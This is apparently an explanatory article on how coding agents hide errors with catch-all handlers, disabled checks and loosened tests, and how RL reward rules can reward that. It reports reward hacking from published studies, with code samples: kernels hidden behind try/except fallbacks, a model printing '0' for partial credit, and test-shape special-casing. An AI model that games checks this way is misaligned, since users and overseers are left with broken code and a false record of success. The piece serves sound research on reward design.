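# Error suppression by coding agents: catch-all handlers, disabled checks and the graders that reward them

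## What it means to silence an error, and what a grader can see

A coding agent is a language model that uses programming tools to read a code base, edit files, and run the program and its tests, then looks at the output and tries again. When a run fails, the agent can find and fix the cause, or it can silence the error by changing code, checks or tests so that the failure no longer shows but its cause remains. This second practice is called error suppression. Agents usually do it by adding a block of code that catches every error and carries on, adding a comment that switches off an automatic check, or rewriting a test so that wrong output passes.

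In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained on X that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions". He suspected that AI companies' reinforcement learning was the cause, though he wrote that he did not know what the companies were doing. To judge whether he was right, we need to know what information about a failure reaches the grader, the program or model that scores an agent's work in training or evaluation.

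### The signals

An exception is an error that occurs while a program runs, such as a division by zero or a search for an entry that a table lacks. A programmer can prepare for one with a try statement, which puts the risky lines after `try` and the response, called a handler, after `except`. According to the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions*, the handler runs only if the exception matches the kind named after `except`, and the program then continues. Otherwise, the exception passes outward to the code that called this code. If no handler matches, the program stops and prints the kind of error and the chain of calls that led to it, so a reader can tell what went wrong and roughly where.

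The name `Exception` matches nearly every kind of exception. A handler that uses it, or that names no kind at all, is a catch-all handler. It catches errors whether or not the programmer foresaw them. If it then doesn't fix the problem, report it or pass it on, it has swallowed the exception. The opposite policy, called fail fast, is to stop with an error as soon as a condition the code relies on turns out to be false.

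Other programs mostly read a program's exit status rather than its error messages. The exit status is a number from 0 to 255 that a finished program returns to the program that started it. By the convention in the GNU C library manual, 0 means success and 1 means failure, and a process that ends with status 0 has made a clean exit. The manual warns against returning a count of errors because the system keeps only eight bits of the number, so a program with 256 errors would return 0.

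A Python script that stops on an unhandled error returns a nonzero exit status. The Python documentation's *Appendix* says that exceptions handled by an except clause "are not errors in this context". So if a handler swallows an exception that would have stopped the script, the exit status indicates success, whatever the program computed afterwards.

An assertion is a line of code that raises an exception if a stated condition is false. A test runs code on a known input and uses assertions to check the output, and a test runner summarizes the results in its own exit status. The runner pytest returns 0 if every test passed, 1 if some failed and 5 if it found no tests, according to *Exit codes* in the pytest documentation.

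Type checkers and linters also examine code without running it. A type checker reports uses of a value that don't fit its type, such as adding a number to a piece of text. According to the documentation for mypy, a Python type checker, a program with reported errors will still run. In strict mode, according to the same documentation (2026), a type error should almost never occur at run time without a matching report, unless the programmer has explicitly circumvented the checker. One way to do that is a type escape, a construct that switches off type checking for a value, such as `any` in TypeScript. Another is a suppression comment, such as `# type: ignore`, which tells the checker to ignore a line or a file. A linter, as described in the Pylint documentation, looks for likely mistakes, breaches of a coding standard and code smells. Linters also have suppression comments, such as `# noqa`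 in Python and `eslint-disable` in JavaScript.

### A total that should be 250

Suppose a shop has three orders, for 100 EUR, 50 EUR and 80 GBP, and a pound is worth 1.25 euros. The total is 100 + 50 + 80 × 1.25 = 250 euros. A file holds the exchange rates, one currency to a line, and two short functions do the work:

```python
def load_rates(path: str) -> dict[str, float]:
    rates = {}
    for line in open(path):
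        code, rate = line.split(",")
        rates[code] = float(rate)
    return rates

def total_in_euros(orders: list[tuple[float, str]],
                   rates: dict[str, float]) -> float:
    total = 0.0
    for amount, currency in orders:
        total += amount * rates[currency]
    return total
```

Someone has typed a stray space into the file, so the line for pounds reads `GBP ,1.25`. The loader stores the rate under "GBP" followed by a space. When the second function looks up "GBP", it finds nothing, raises an exception and stops.

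The fix is to add one call to `strip()` in the parsing line, `rates[code.strip()] = float(rate)`, which removes the space from the code. The lookup then finds the rate, and the total comes to 250.

A catch-all handler also gets rid of the crash:

```python
        try:
            total += amount * rates[currency]
        except Exception:
            continue
```

The function now skips the order in pounds and returns 150. Nothing in its output marks that figure as incomplete.

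An agent might instead swap the lookup for `rates.get(currency)`, which returns the empty value `None` when the entry is missing. A type checker reports an error here because a number can't be multiplied by `None`. According to *Kinds of types* in the mypy documentation, most operations on a value that may be `None` require an explicit check first. Adding `# type: ignore` to the line suppresses the type checker's error, but the program still crashes because multiplying 80 by `None` raises a different kind of exception at run time. Writing `rates.get(currency, 0.0)` prevents both the type error and the crash by supplying a fallback, the value or alternative code path that a program uses when the intended one fails. The fallback here prices the pound at zero, so the total is again 150.

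If the test asserts that the total equals 250, it fails on 150, but an agent can make it pass by loosening the assertion, which means weakening it so that wrong behaviour also satisfies it. An assertion of "at least 0", for example, accepts 250, 150 and 0. The original code would still fail the loosened test because it crashes before it has a total to compare, so in this example loosening the test only helps when combined with the handler or the fallback.

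| Version | Result | Exit status | Type checker | Test: equals 250 | Test: at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | crash | nonzero | no report | fails | fails |
| Space stripped | 250 | 0 | no report | passes | passes |
| Catch-all handler | 150 | 0 | no report | fails | passes |
| Lookup with suppression comment | crash | nonzero | report hidden | fails | fails |
| Lookup with fallback of zero | 150 | 0 | no report | fails | passes |

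Only the strict test distinguishes the repair from the other versions, and only because it loads the faulty file. A test that supplied its own clean list of rates would get 250 from all five versions, including the original that crashes. To find out how code handles a fault, a tester has to introduce one on purpose, such as the stray space, and check whether the code reports it. Engineers call this fault injection.

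### Silencing and handling

Experienced programmers use all of these constructs for good reasons, so their presence in a file proves little. Code handles an error rather than silencing it if whoever wrote the code foresaw the failure, the response is right for the caller, and someone can still find out that the failure happened.

Most style guides discourage catch-all handlers because a programmer cannot foresee every error that might occur in the protected lines. For this reason, Ubuntu's *Handling exceptions* calls catching everything a bad idea in most cases, though it allows catching the specific error raised when text will not convert to a number. In the euro function, `except Exception` would suppress the error from a misspelled variable name as well as the one from a missing rate, and the misspelling would leave every order out of the total.

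Secure-coding guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) requires each exception handler to leave the program doing something its specification provides for. The handler may recover, or it may raise the exception again with more information. The caller of the euro function asked for the total of three orders and received the total of two. If the specification had asked for the sum of the orders with known rates and a list of the others, the function would have been correct to skip the order in pounds and list it.

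Logging an error does not make it right to return a wrong value. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum reader GreaterWrong, gives the example of a function that fetches a number from a database and, on any error, logs a warning and returns 0. According to the post, the calling code cannot distinguish a stored zero from a broken connection, which could be disastrous if the number is the price of an item in a shop. Someone may eventually find the error in the log, but by then the shop may have given the item away.

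Plenty of code that looks suspicious passes the same three-part test. A web server should not go down because one request hit a bug, so its outermost layer catches everything, records the exception in full, sends that visitor an error page and moves on to the next request. Bicking, in *Good catch all exceptions*, sees no harm in catching everything if the handler then re-raises the exception. A test runner may catch whatever each test throws and raise all the exceptions together at the end. Similarly, the *blind-except (BLE001)* rule in Ruff, Astral's Python linter, flags catch-all handlers but exempts those that re-raise the exception or log it with its trace. OpenSSF even permits code to ignore an error silently if it occurs while closing a file or network connection and has no effect on what the program does next.

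*Common issues and solutions*, in the mypy documentation, describes putting a suppression comment on the import line when a library ships without type information, because the checker has no types for that library. It recommends naming the particular error in the comment so that other errors are not hidden. Assertions can also be too strict. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 does not come out as exactly 0.3, and a sensible test allows a tiny tolerance. A test that accepts values within a billionth of 250 is looser than one that requires exactly 250, but it still rejects 150.

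The same line can handle an error in one program and silence it in another, so counting the catch-all handlers or suppression comments in a code base gives only the number of places to look.

### How a score becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt with a reward, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025), training against rewards that a program can verify became a major stage of language-model development in 2025. Code suits this method because a unit test either passes or fails (Karpathy, quoted in Willison, 2026), whereas good writing is much harder to score. Instead of a test suite, *CodeScaler* (2026) uses a second model, called a reward model, to score each program.

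A common procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). The model writes several attempts at the same task and the grader gives each a reward. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

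Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and A_i is the group-relative advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces that attempt. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) used groups of eight attempts and gave every token (word fragment) the advantage of the whole attempt, so a needless handler in a high-scoring program gets the same advantage as the lines that solved the task. Limits on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep a single group from changing the model much, so a habit forms only when many groups reinforce it.

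Suppose two of eight attempts at the euro task strip the space, two add the catch-all handler and four still crash. If the grader gives a reward of 1 for a clean exit and 0 otherwise, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the repairs and the handlers each get +1 and the crashes get −1. Training therefore reinforces `except Exception` exactly as much as `strip()`. If the grader instead gives 1 only for a total of 250, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The repairs then get +1.73, while the handlers and the crashes both get −0.58.

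The two graders differ more on a task too hard for the model. Suppose none of the eight attempts finds the stray space, and four of them add the handler. The strict grader gives all eight a zero, and identical rewards provide no relative signal, as *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* notes. The clean-exit grader still gives the four handlers +1 and the four crashes −1, so the model can learn only to silence the error. The strict grader also favors the handler here if the reward rule penalizes crashes more than other failures, as some published rules do.

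Reward hacking means scoring well by a route that the grader's designers did not intend. The model doesn't need to plan it. Models learn from human code, which contains many careless handlers, and if a model writes one by chance, the grader can reinforce it. A model trained only to imitate human code would also write some of these handlers, which makes it harder to blame reinforcement learning for them. *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* blames the training outright, but offers only an illustrative snippet and personal observation, with no measurements. The arithmetic above shows what a clean-exit grader would reinforce, but not whether AI companies used graders like that.

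Failing a user's own checks has different consequences from failing a training grader. The training grader scores an attempt once, on inputs chosen beforehand, and usually nobody runs the code again. The shop runs the euro function every month on a new file. A crash during development does the owner little harm, because the error message leads straight to the missing rate, while a total that is 100 euros short may go unnoticed until the accounts fail to balance. A clean-exit grader penalizes the crash and accepts the wrong total.

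The user's tests and linter settings normally sit in the same repository as the code, where the agent can edit them. Designers of training runs and evaluations can instead score with hidden tests that the agent can neither see nor edit. The agent cannot loosen the assertions in hidden tests, but these tests cover only the inputs their writers thought of, and a handler that swallows an exception on any other input does not lower the agent's score. A user can in principle catch what such tests miss by reading the change, checking the log, or asking why three orders produced the total for only two. But many users just look at whether the automated checks passed, and those checks often rely on the same exit status that a training grader would use.

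When an agent hides an error, we need to establish which signal the grader used and whether the agent could suppress that signal without fixing the error.

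## Reward rules that charge extra for a crash

Researchers who train models to write code usually publish their reward rule as a formula, so readers can work out what score a silenced error would get. A strict pass-or-fail rule scores a crash and a wrong answer the same, but several published rules score a crash lower. Under those rules, a catch-all handler that turns a crash into a wrong answer raises the score without bringing the program any closer to solving the task.

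### Four outcomes and a break-even point

*CodeRL* (2022) is an early example that later papers on code training cite. It trained a model with 770 million parameters on half of APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems from coding websites. Each program the model wrote received a reward of −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it stopped with a runtime error, −0.3 if it ran but failed any unit test, and +1 if it passed them all.

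Suppose an agent under this rule has a program that crashes. It can silence the error with a catch-all handler and a fallback, which produces a wrong answer and a score of −0.3. Or it can attempt a repair that succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the program crashing. The expected score of the repair is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-0.6) = 1.6p - 0.6$$

Attempting a real repair has a higher expected reward than silencing the error only if the chance of success, p, exceeds 0.3/1.6 = 0.1875. At a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.44 for attempting the repair and −0.3 for silencing the error.

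The agent can also attempt the repair inside a catch-all handler. A failed attempt then scores −0.3 instead of −0.6, so the expected score is p − 0.3(1 − p). If the handler does not lower p, this is 0.3(1 − p) higher than the expected score of an unprotected repair. At p = 0.5, the wrapped repair's expected score is 0.35 and the unprotected repair's is 0.2. The wrapped repair also beats plain silencing whenever p is above zero. An agent that maximized this score would therefore keep trying to solve the task and wrap nearly everything it wrote, which is close to the habit Karpathy complained about.

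A handler can lower p, for instance if a unit test expects the program to raise an error on bad input. Even so, if p is 0.5 without the handler, adding it increases the agent's expected reward under this rule as long as p stays above about 0.385.

The break-even of 0.1875 assumes that every failed repair crashes. If half of them run and give a wrong answer instead, the break-even falls to about 0.10. Actual success rates in *CodeRL* were lower than either figure. After training, the model solved 2.69% of the test problems with a single program, and 7.08% of the introductory ones. These are averages, and on some easy problems a repair may well have had the higher expected reward.

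Training subtracted a baseline program's score from the score of each attempt. The baseline was the program that the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. If the baseline crashes (−0.6) and another attempt silences the same error (−0.3), the difference is +0.3, and training makes the silenced version more likely. The designers meant imperfect programs to get credit for beating the baseline. Without the baseline, every incorrect program got a negative score, and the model solved 1.36% of problems on the first try, compared with 2.20% with the baseline.

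The results show no sign that the model began silencing errors on a large scale. After training, its programs compiled more often and passed more tests. They were also more likely to stop with a runtime error and less likely to run to completion and fail a test. Widespread silencing would have had the opposite effect on both of those rates.

### Why a smaller penalty does not help

In *TORL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained models to solve competition mathematics by writing code partway through an answer. An interpreter runs the code and returns its output, or the last line of the error message, and the model continues. A correct final answer gets +1 and an incorrect one −1. In an ablation, a run that changes one setting to measure its effect, they deducted a further 0.5 from any response containing code that did not execute, because successful execution correlated with correct answers. Their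 main runs scored only the answer.

The penalty depends on whether the code crashes, and the main score depends on the answer, so a handler that suppresses the crash raises the total score whether the answer is right or wrong. The total rises from −1.5 to −1 for a wrong answer, and from 0.5 to 1 if the model reaches the right answer despite broken code.

The effect is clearest on a problem too hard for the model. Suppose all eight attempts in a group give wrong answers, six with code that crashes and two with code that silences the error. The rewards are six times −1.5 and twice −1, with a mean of −1.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.217. The group-relative advantages are

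$$A_{\text{crash}} = \frac{-1.5 + 1.375}{0.217} \approx -0.58 \qquad A_{\text{silenced}} = \frac{-1 + 1.375}{0.217} \approx +1.73$$

In the euro example, the strict grader gave +1.73 to each of two genuine repairs among eight attempts. Here two silenced wrong answers get the same +1.73. Li and colleagues used groups of sixteen, where twelve crashes and four silenced wrong answers give the same numbers.

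Making the penalty smaller does not avoid this. With a penalty of d, the crashing attempts score −1 − d, the mean is −1 − 0.75d, and the standard deviation is about 0.433d. The crashes lie 0.25d below the mean and the silenced attempts 0.75d above it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels d, so penalties of 0.01 and 0.5 both produce −0.58 for the crashes and +1.73 for the silenced attempts. (Some implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only for a penalty about as small as the constant.) Without a penalty, all eight rewards are equal, so the group provides no training signal.

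The size of the penalty matters when at least one attempt succeeds. With one correct answer, two silenced errors and five crashes, a penalty of 0.5 gives the silenced attempts an advantage of about +0.08, so training still reinforces them slightly. A penalty of 0.1 gives them about −0.27, so training discourages them. A small penalty is therefore mostly harmless on problems the model sometimes solves, but on problems it never solves, a small penalty favours silencing errors as strongly as a large one.

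*EmbodyAgent* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to control a simulated robot arm by writing Python. Each block of code that raises a runtime error lowers the reward by 0.05, but any successful episode scores at least 0.8 and no failure scores above zero. The method discards every group of eight episodes in which all succeed or all fail. In the remaining groups, a failure without errors usually scores below the mean, so training discourages it, though less than it discourages a failure with errors.

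Their run also shows that a penalty may take a long time to change behaviour. Fewer than 5 of 100 test episodes ended in runtime errors during rounds 11 to 20, but the number rose to between 63 and 69 in rounds 24 to 32, even though the penalty applied throughout. Dai and colleagues attribute the rise to error messages that stayed in the model's context and to episodes that succeeded despite repeated errors, which still reinforced the code that caused them. By round 64 the count had fallen to 14 and the success rate had reached 84%. They credit this improvement to the penalty combined with limits on long error loops during training.

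### What the penalties did in practice

In the ablation by Li and colleagues, penalizing code that does not execute did not improve accuracy. They suggest that the penalty may have pushed the model towards overly simple code, which rarely fails but solves fewer problems. An exception handler would be another way to avoid the penalty. Their analysis of tool use found that the share of code running without errors rose steadily over training, although the main runs had no penalty.

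An agent that can read its own error messages loses useful information when it hides them. In one example from Li and colleagues, the interpreter returned a message that an integer cannot be indexed like a list, and the model corrected its code and reached the right answer. If a handler had suppressed that exception, the model would have seen only the fallback value. The reward rule reflects this loss only if the final answer is wrong.

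*CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty to each turn separately. The model answers questions about images by writing Python that crops, measures or draws on them, often over several turns. A turn whose code fails gets −0.5 and any other turn gets 0. Each turn's total also includes a fifth of the next turn's total, so if only the second of three turns fails, the totals are −0.1, −0.5 and 0. Training normalizes these totals over the batch and applies each one only to the words of its own turn. An error handler in the second turn would remove the whole penalty, and training would directly credit the turn that contains the handler.

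Adding this penalty to the rest of the reward raised the share of code executions that succeeded from 91% to 99%, and average accuracy from 67.5% to 68.1%. Better code could explain the rise in successful executions, but so could code that hides its errors, and the paper does not separate the two. A simpler run that scored only the answer and its format reached 97% successful executions with no penalty for failures.

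Song and colleagues did find a model exploiting a different reward, which gave credit for successful tool calls when the answer was right. The model answered "5" to a question and added a code block containing only a comment that no code was needed. The training log recorded a tool success rate of 100%. There was no error to suppress, but the case shows that a model can learn to write code that does nothing useful but runs without failing.

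### The case for partial credit

Designers who give different failures different scores are mostly trying to avoid sparse rewards, which leave many groups with all zeros. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, ask how a system can learn from a reward for passing all tests "when almost nothing passes". Of the three open models they tried on competition-style problems, the best passed all tests on 14.3% of the problems and the worst on 1.3%. If a model had a 1.3% chance of passing on every problem, about 90% of its groups of eight programs would contain no passing program.

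Their remedy is partial credit, a score for getting part of the way. A program gets 0.2 if it parses as valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. Above that, the score rises with the share of tests passed, up to 1. (This counts for 60% of the total reward, and a scan for security problems supplies the rest.)

A program that crashes before printing therefore gets 0.2, and the same program with a handler that prints a zero gets 0.6. This gain of 0.4 is as large as the gain from turning a wrong answer into a full pass. A repair that either passes every test or crashes must pass more than half the time to score higher on average than the handler.

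Sijwali and Saha designed this scale to address a different fault, programs that print nothing. Such programs accounted for about a quarter of the failures in their first tests, often because the code computed a value but didn't print it. Only about 5% of the failures were crashes, so a handler would have had few exceptions to catch.

The paper's evidence that partial credit works is weak. It comes from only 20 test problems per model. The best model trained with partial credit wrote valid Python for 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on a single problem, where the starting model had passed none. Two other trained versions wrote valid Python less often than the starting model. The paper does not yet include a comparison with a pass-or-fail reward.

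In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast programs and compared their full reward with a plain pass-or-fail reward. The full reward gives −0.05 if there is no program to extract, 0 if the program does not compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong answer. Every correct program gets at least 0.15, and a fast one can get up to 1.26. Before this training, the model produced correct programs for 11.1% of the test tasks. The full reward raised this to 54.6% and the pass-or-fail reward to 50.0%.

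When Jing and colleagues kept the reward for speed but removed the scores for failed programs, the figure was only 39.5%. They used one random seed for every version and write that the comparison cannot show that any component is necessary. Still, the pass-or-fail run got most of the improvement without rewarding a wrong answer more than a crash. Sparse rewards are a bigger obstacle for a model that almost never succeeds than for one that starts at 11%.

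A heavier penalty for crashes can have a different reason. In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learns to rewrite the prompts given to a code-writing model and receives −2 when the resulting code fails to execute. The designers penalize this more than a wrong output because code that does not run gives "no usable functional signal for learning". This makes sense for a training rule based only on test results, though a programmer usually learns more from a crash than from a wrong output.

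Rewarding only the final answer can also harm tool use. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a model trained this way improved at first but then fell below a comparison model without tools, while a shrinking share of its code ran successfully. Every tool call in an attempt with a wrong answer got a negative advantage, even retries that had repaired an earlier error. The researchers responded by adjusting the advantages of the words that form tool calls and having the model practise on calls from earlier successful attempts. Other designers might well want to reward working code separately instead.

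Other ways of adding detail to a sparse reward give agents less reason to suppress errors. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes one method that adds a score for structural similarity to a reference solution and another that rewards good reasoning only if the code runs successfully and is correct. Under the second method, code that catches an error but returns a wrong answer gets no extra reward.

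### The case against it

*Agnostics* (2025), a project for training models to program in any language, provides the most direct evidence that a model can exploit credit for a clean exit. The researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter model a reward of 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for a program that gave a wrong output but ended without an error. The average partial reward rose faster than the full reward. In the attempts they inspected, the model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". The model scored below their comparison model on two sets of test problems, and they concluded that it had learned to abuse the partial credit.

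A program that only prints "0" is a fallback with no attempt at the real computation, and it needs no handler because it has no exception to catch. When a wrong answer without a crash earns 0.2 and a crash earns nothing, attempting a real solution is worth the risk only if it succeeds more than one time in five.

The same calculation works for any reward rule. If a crash scores c, a wrong answer with a clean exit scores w and a success scores s, a repair that succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes has a higher expected score than silencing the error when p exceeds (w − c)/(s − c).

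| Rule | Crash | Wrong answer, clean exit | Success | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeRL* | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Li and colleagues, with penalty | −1.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| *Agnostics*, with partial credit | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Sijwali and Saha, tests only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Jing and colleagues, slow program | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Jing and colleagues, fastest program | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 0.04 |
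| Pass or fail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*ReTool* (2025), which also trains models to use code while reasoning, avoids the problem by scoring only the final answer. It omits any reward for executable code, partly to "alleviate reward hacking". *Tool-R1* (2025) instead combines a second model's judgement of the answer with a reward for the share of code blocks that run without runtime errors. A handler that catches and ignores every exception would raise that share.

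With a pass-or-fail reward on hidden tests, silencing an error earns a reward only if the fallback value happens to pass the tests. If the chance of that is f and a repair passes with probability p, the repair has the higher expected reward whenever p is greater than f. For a test where the correct total is 250 euros, f is close to zero, but it is higher if the right answer is often 0, an empty list or "no". The handler that skips the order would also pass a test in which the only order in pounds is for 0 GBP.

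Rewarding the fraction of tests passed works in much the same way if a crash counts as an ordinary failure. *MONA* (2025) uses such a rule in a coding experiment, scoring a test that raises an error the same as one that returns the wrong result. However, silencing errors can again have an advantage if a grader feeds several inputs to one running program. A crash on the first input then loses the credit for all the others, whereas a handler that catches the error lets the program continue and earn that credit.

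Even the strict rule does not discourage needless handlers. A repair wrapped in a handler passes with probability p + (1 − p)f, which is at least p unless the handler itself breaks something. When f is zero, the wrapped and unwrapped versions get the same reward. A model that learned to add needless handlers from human code could therefore keep adding them through any amount of such training.

*CodeRL*, *TORL*, *CodeDance* and *SecureCodeRL*, the four papers behind the main rules here, do not report any search for catch-all handlers. They counted test outcomes, clean executions or security warnings, and a program that suppresses an exception can count as a clean execution. The rules therefore create an incentive to add handlers, but the papers don't show that any of their models did so. In a training run for GPU code, researchers read what the model had written and did find handlers.

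## A model that hid failing GPU code behind try/except

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. In *Kevin* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Baronio, Marsella and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter language model, Kevin-32B, to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for its GPUs. In early experiments, some programs written by smaller models wrapped a broken kernel in a catch-all handler, so that existing library code did the work when the kernel failed. The paper does not report such handlers from Kevin-32B, whose training included a rule against them.

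### The task and the reward

The tasks come from KernelBench, a set of 250 problems based on PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. In each problem, the model gets a short PyTorch program, called the reference, and must write a faster version that uses custom kernels. Level 1 has 100 basic operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 sequences of operations that a good kernel can merge. Baronio and colleagues trained on 90 problems from each of these two levels and tested on the remaining 20 plus 80 new ones. In the prompt, they barred the model from using almost all of `torch.nn`, PyTorch's collection of ready-made neural-network parts.

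The grader runs the submitted program on random inputs and compares the output with the reference's. If the outputs match, it also measures the running time. The score is

$$S = \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}} \cdot \left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right)$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the speedup. A crash scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

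During training, Kevin-32B made 16 parallel attempts at each task and wrote four versions of the kernel in each attempt, one per turn. Before each revision, it received its earlier kernels, short summaries of its reasoning, and either an error message or the speedup. A failed kernel can lead to a fast one later, so each turn's reward was its own score plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. Training then computed group-relative advantages over all 64 turns.

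### How a failed kernel gets a full score

One example in the paper concerns ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    try:
        return custom_relu(x)         # the model's own CUDA kernel
    except Exception:
        print("Custom kernel failed, using default ReLU")
        return torch.nn.ReLU()(x)     # the reference operation
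```

When the grader calls `forward`, the custom kernel fails to compile and raises an exception. The handler catches it, prints a message and calls the PyTorch operation instead. This returns the right numbers in about the same time as the reference, because both run the same code. The grader records a correct kernel with a speedup of about 1.

The handler prints a message, so anyone reading the output would learn of the failure. But the message affects neither the score nor the feedback, so the model would still read that its answer was correct and could be faster.

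A kernel that runs but returns wrong numbers raises no exception, so the handler cannot save it from failing the comparison.

In the euro example, the fallback gave a wrong total, and a strict test caught it. Here the fallback gives the right answer on every input, so more tests or hidden tests would not catch it. It still defeats the purpose of the task, which was to write a working kernel, though a user might welcome it as a safety net in a finished product.

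| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Crash or wrong output | 0 |
| Working kernel, half PyTorch's speed | 0.8 |
| Handler with PyTorch fallback | 1.3 |
| Working kernel, same speed as PyTorch | 1.3 |
| Working kernel, twice PyTorch's speed | 2.3 |

The fallback scores higher than every working kernel that is slower than PyTorch, and slow kernels are common. After training, 46% of Kevin-32B's attempts on the test tasks produced a correct kernel. The average speedup was 0.40, counting failures as zero, so the successful attempts averaged about 0.40/0.46 = 0.87. That corresponds to an average score of 1.17, which is lower than a fallback would have scored.

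As with the rules that penalize crashes, a model gets the highest expected score by attempting the task inside a handler. Suppose a kernel runs at twice PyTorch's speed one time in five and raises an exception the rest of the time. Its expected score is 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46 without a handler and 0.46 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.50 with one that falls back to PyTorch.

Adding discounted rewards from later turns to the first turn's reward would not remove this advantage. If a model used the fallback in all four turns, the reward for its first turn would be 1.3 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064) ≈ 2.11. If its code crashed in the first three turns and it then wrote a kernel twice as fast as PyTorch, that reward would be only 0.064 × 2.3 ≈ 0.15.

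For a weak model, comparing attempts within a group makes the problem worse. If 15 of 16 single-turn attempts fail and one uses the fallback, the fallback gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If one of the failures were a genuine kernel at half PyTorch's speed, the fallback would get +3.26 and that kernel +1.87. Baronio and colleagues similarly observed reward hacking mainly when the tasks were too hard for the model, which they explain by noting that a hacked kernel was then often the only attempt with a positive reward.

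These figures may not match what the smaller models received, because runs on those models also gave credit for intermediate steps such as compiling and executing, according to the researchers' blog post, *Kevin-32B* (2025). The researchers dropped this credit because it led models to write kernels that compiled but were incorrect. They call reward hacking frequent in the early runs but do not give a count of the handlers.

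### Banning two words

Baronio and colleagues responded by giving a reward of 0 to any kernel that contained `try` or `except`. They did the same for `torch.nn`, which some programs used to copy the reference openly, and for `pass`, which others used to define an empty class that inherited everything from the reference. They also switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, so that more of the honest attempts would earn a reward.

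The word ban takes little compute and stops the handler shown above. It also rejects legitimate code, such as a handler that re-raises an exception with a clearer message, or a `try` block that ensures the program frees its memory. A filter that matches letters rather than Python keywords would even reject a variable called `entry`. The later system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) avoids such false matches by parsing each program into a syntax tree before looking for forbidden constructs.

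The ban on try/except does little harm for a single kernel in a sandbox, because the program doesn't need to keep running after an error. But nobody could write a reliable web server under this rule, because a server has to handle errors and keep running.

Many fallbacks need neither word. The euro example uses `rates.get(currency, 0.0)`, and an ordinary `if` statement can make the program fall back to PyTorch. Python's `contextlib.suppress(Exception)` discards exceptions without either keyword, and an empty class can contain a docstring instead of `pass`.

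*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes an extreme case of an `if` statement that bypasses the kernel. The test inputs for one ReLU problem were all positive, so the correct output was the same as the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned inputs of the tested shape unchanged and used a genuine CUDA kernel for all other shapes. Its measured speedup was 374, which would have given it a score of 374.3 under Kevin's formula. The branch kept the kernel out of the graded run, as the handler did, although there was no error to suppress.

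Baronio and colleagues report no run without the word ban, so its effect is unmeasured. Kevin-32B solved 82% of the test tasks in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B, but that gain reflects the whole training method. The stronger model still took shortcuts. On Level 2, it wrote kernels for the easy operations and left the compute-heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

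### Six ways to avoid using a kernel

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a GPU language that resembles Python. A program gets a reward of 0 if it fails to compile or gives a wrong output. Otherwise its reward is σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where speedup is measured against code from PyTorch's own compiler and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A fallback that matched the compiler's speed would get 0.55, while a working kernel at half that speed would get 0.43.

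They found six types of hack, and none of their examples uses an exception handler. The closest to Kevin's case is what they call ghost optimization. The program checks whether an extension is missing, uses PyTorch's attention operation if it is, and otherwise calls an optimized Triton kernel. The condition is always true, so the optimized branch never runs. Programmers often write such checks for legitimate reasons, because an extension might not be installed on some machines. To recognize the hack, a reader has to know that the condition can never be false.

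Tehrani and colleagues first apply a static reachability check, which examines the code without running it. Starting from the main class, the check collects every name the code mentions, then every name mentioned in those definitions, and so on. If it finds no custom kernel, the program scores 0. But the ghost optimization mentions its kernel in the branch that never runs, so it passes the check as described. They therefore ask a second copy of GPT-5 to judge the program against a list of known hacks, with an extra category for new ones.

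The table below applies three checks, as their designers describe them, to Kevin's handler and the six types. The launch check, from a different project, records whether a custom kernel ran. Each row assumes the program contains no other custom kernel.

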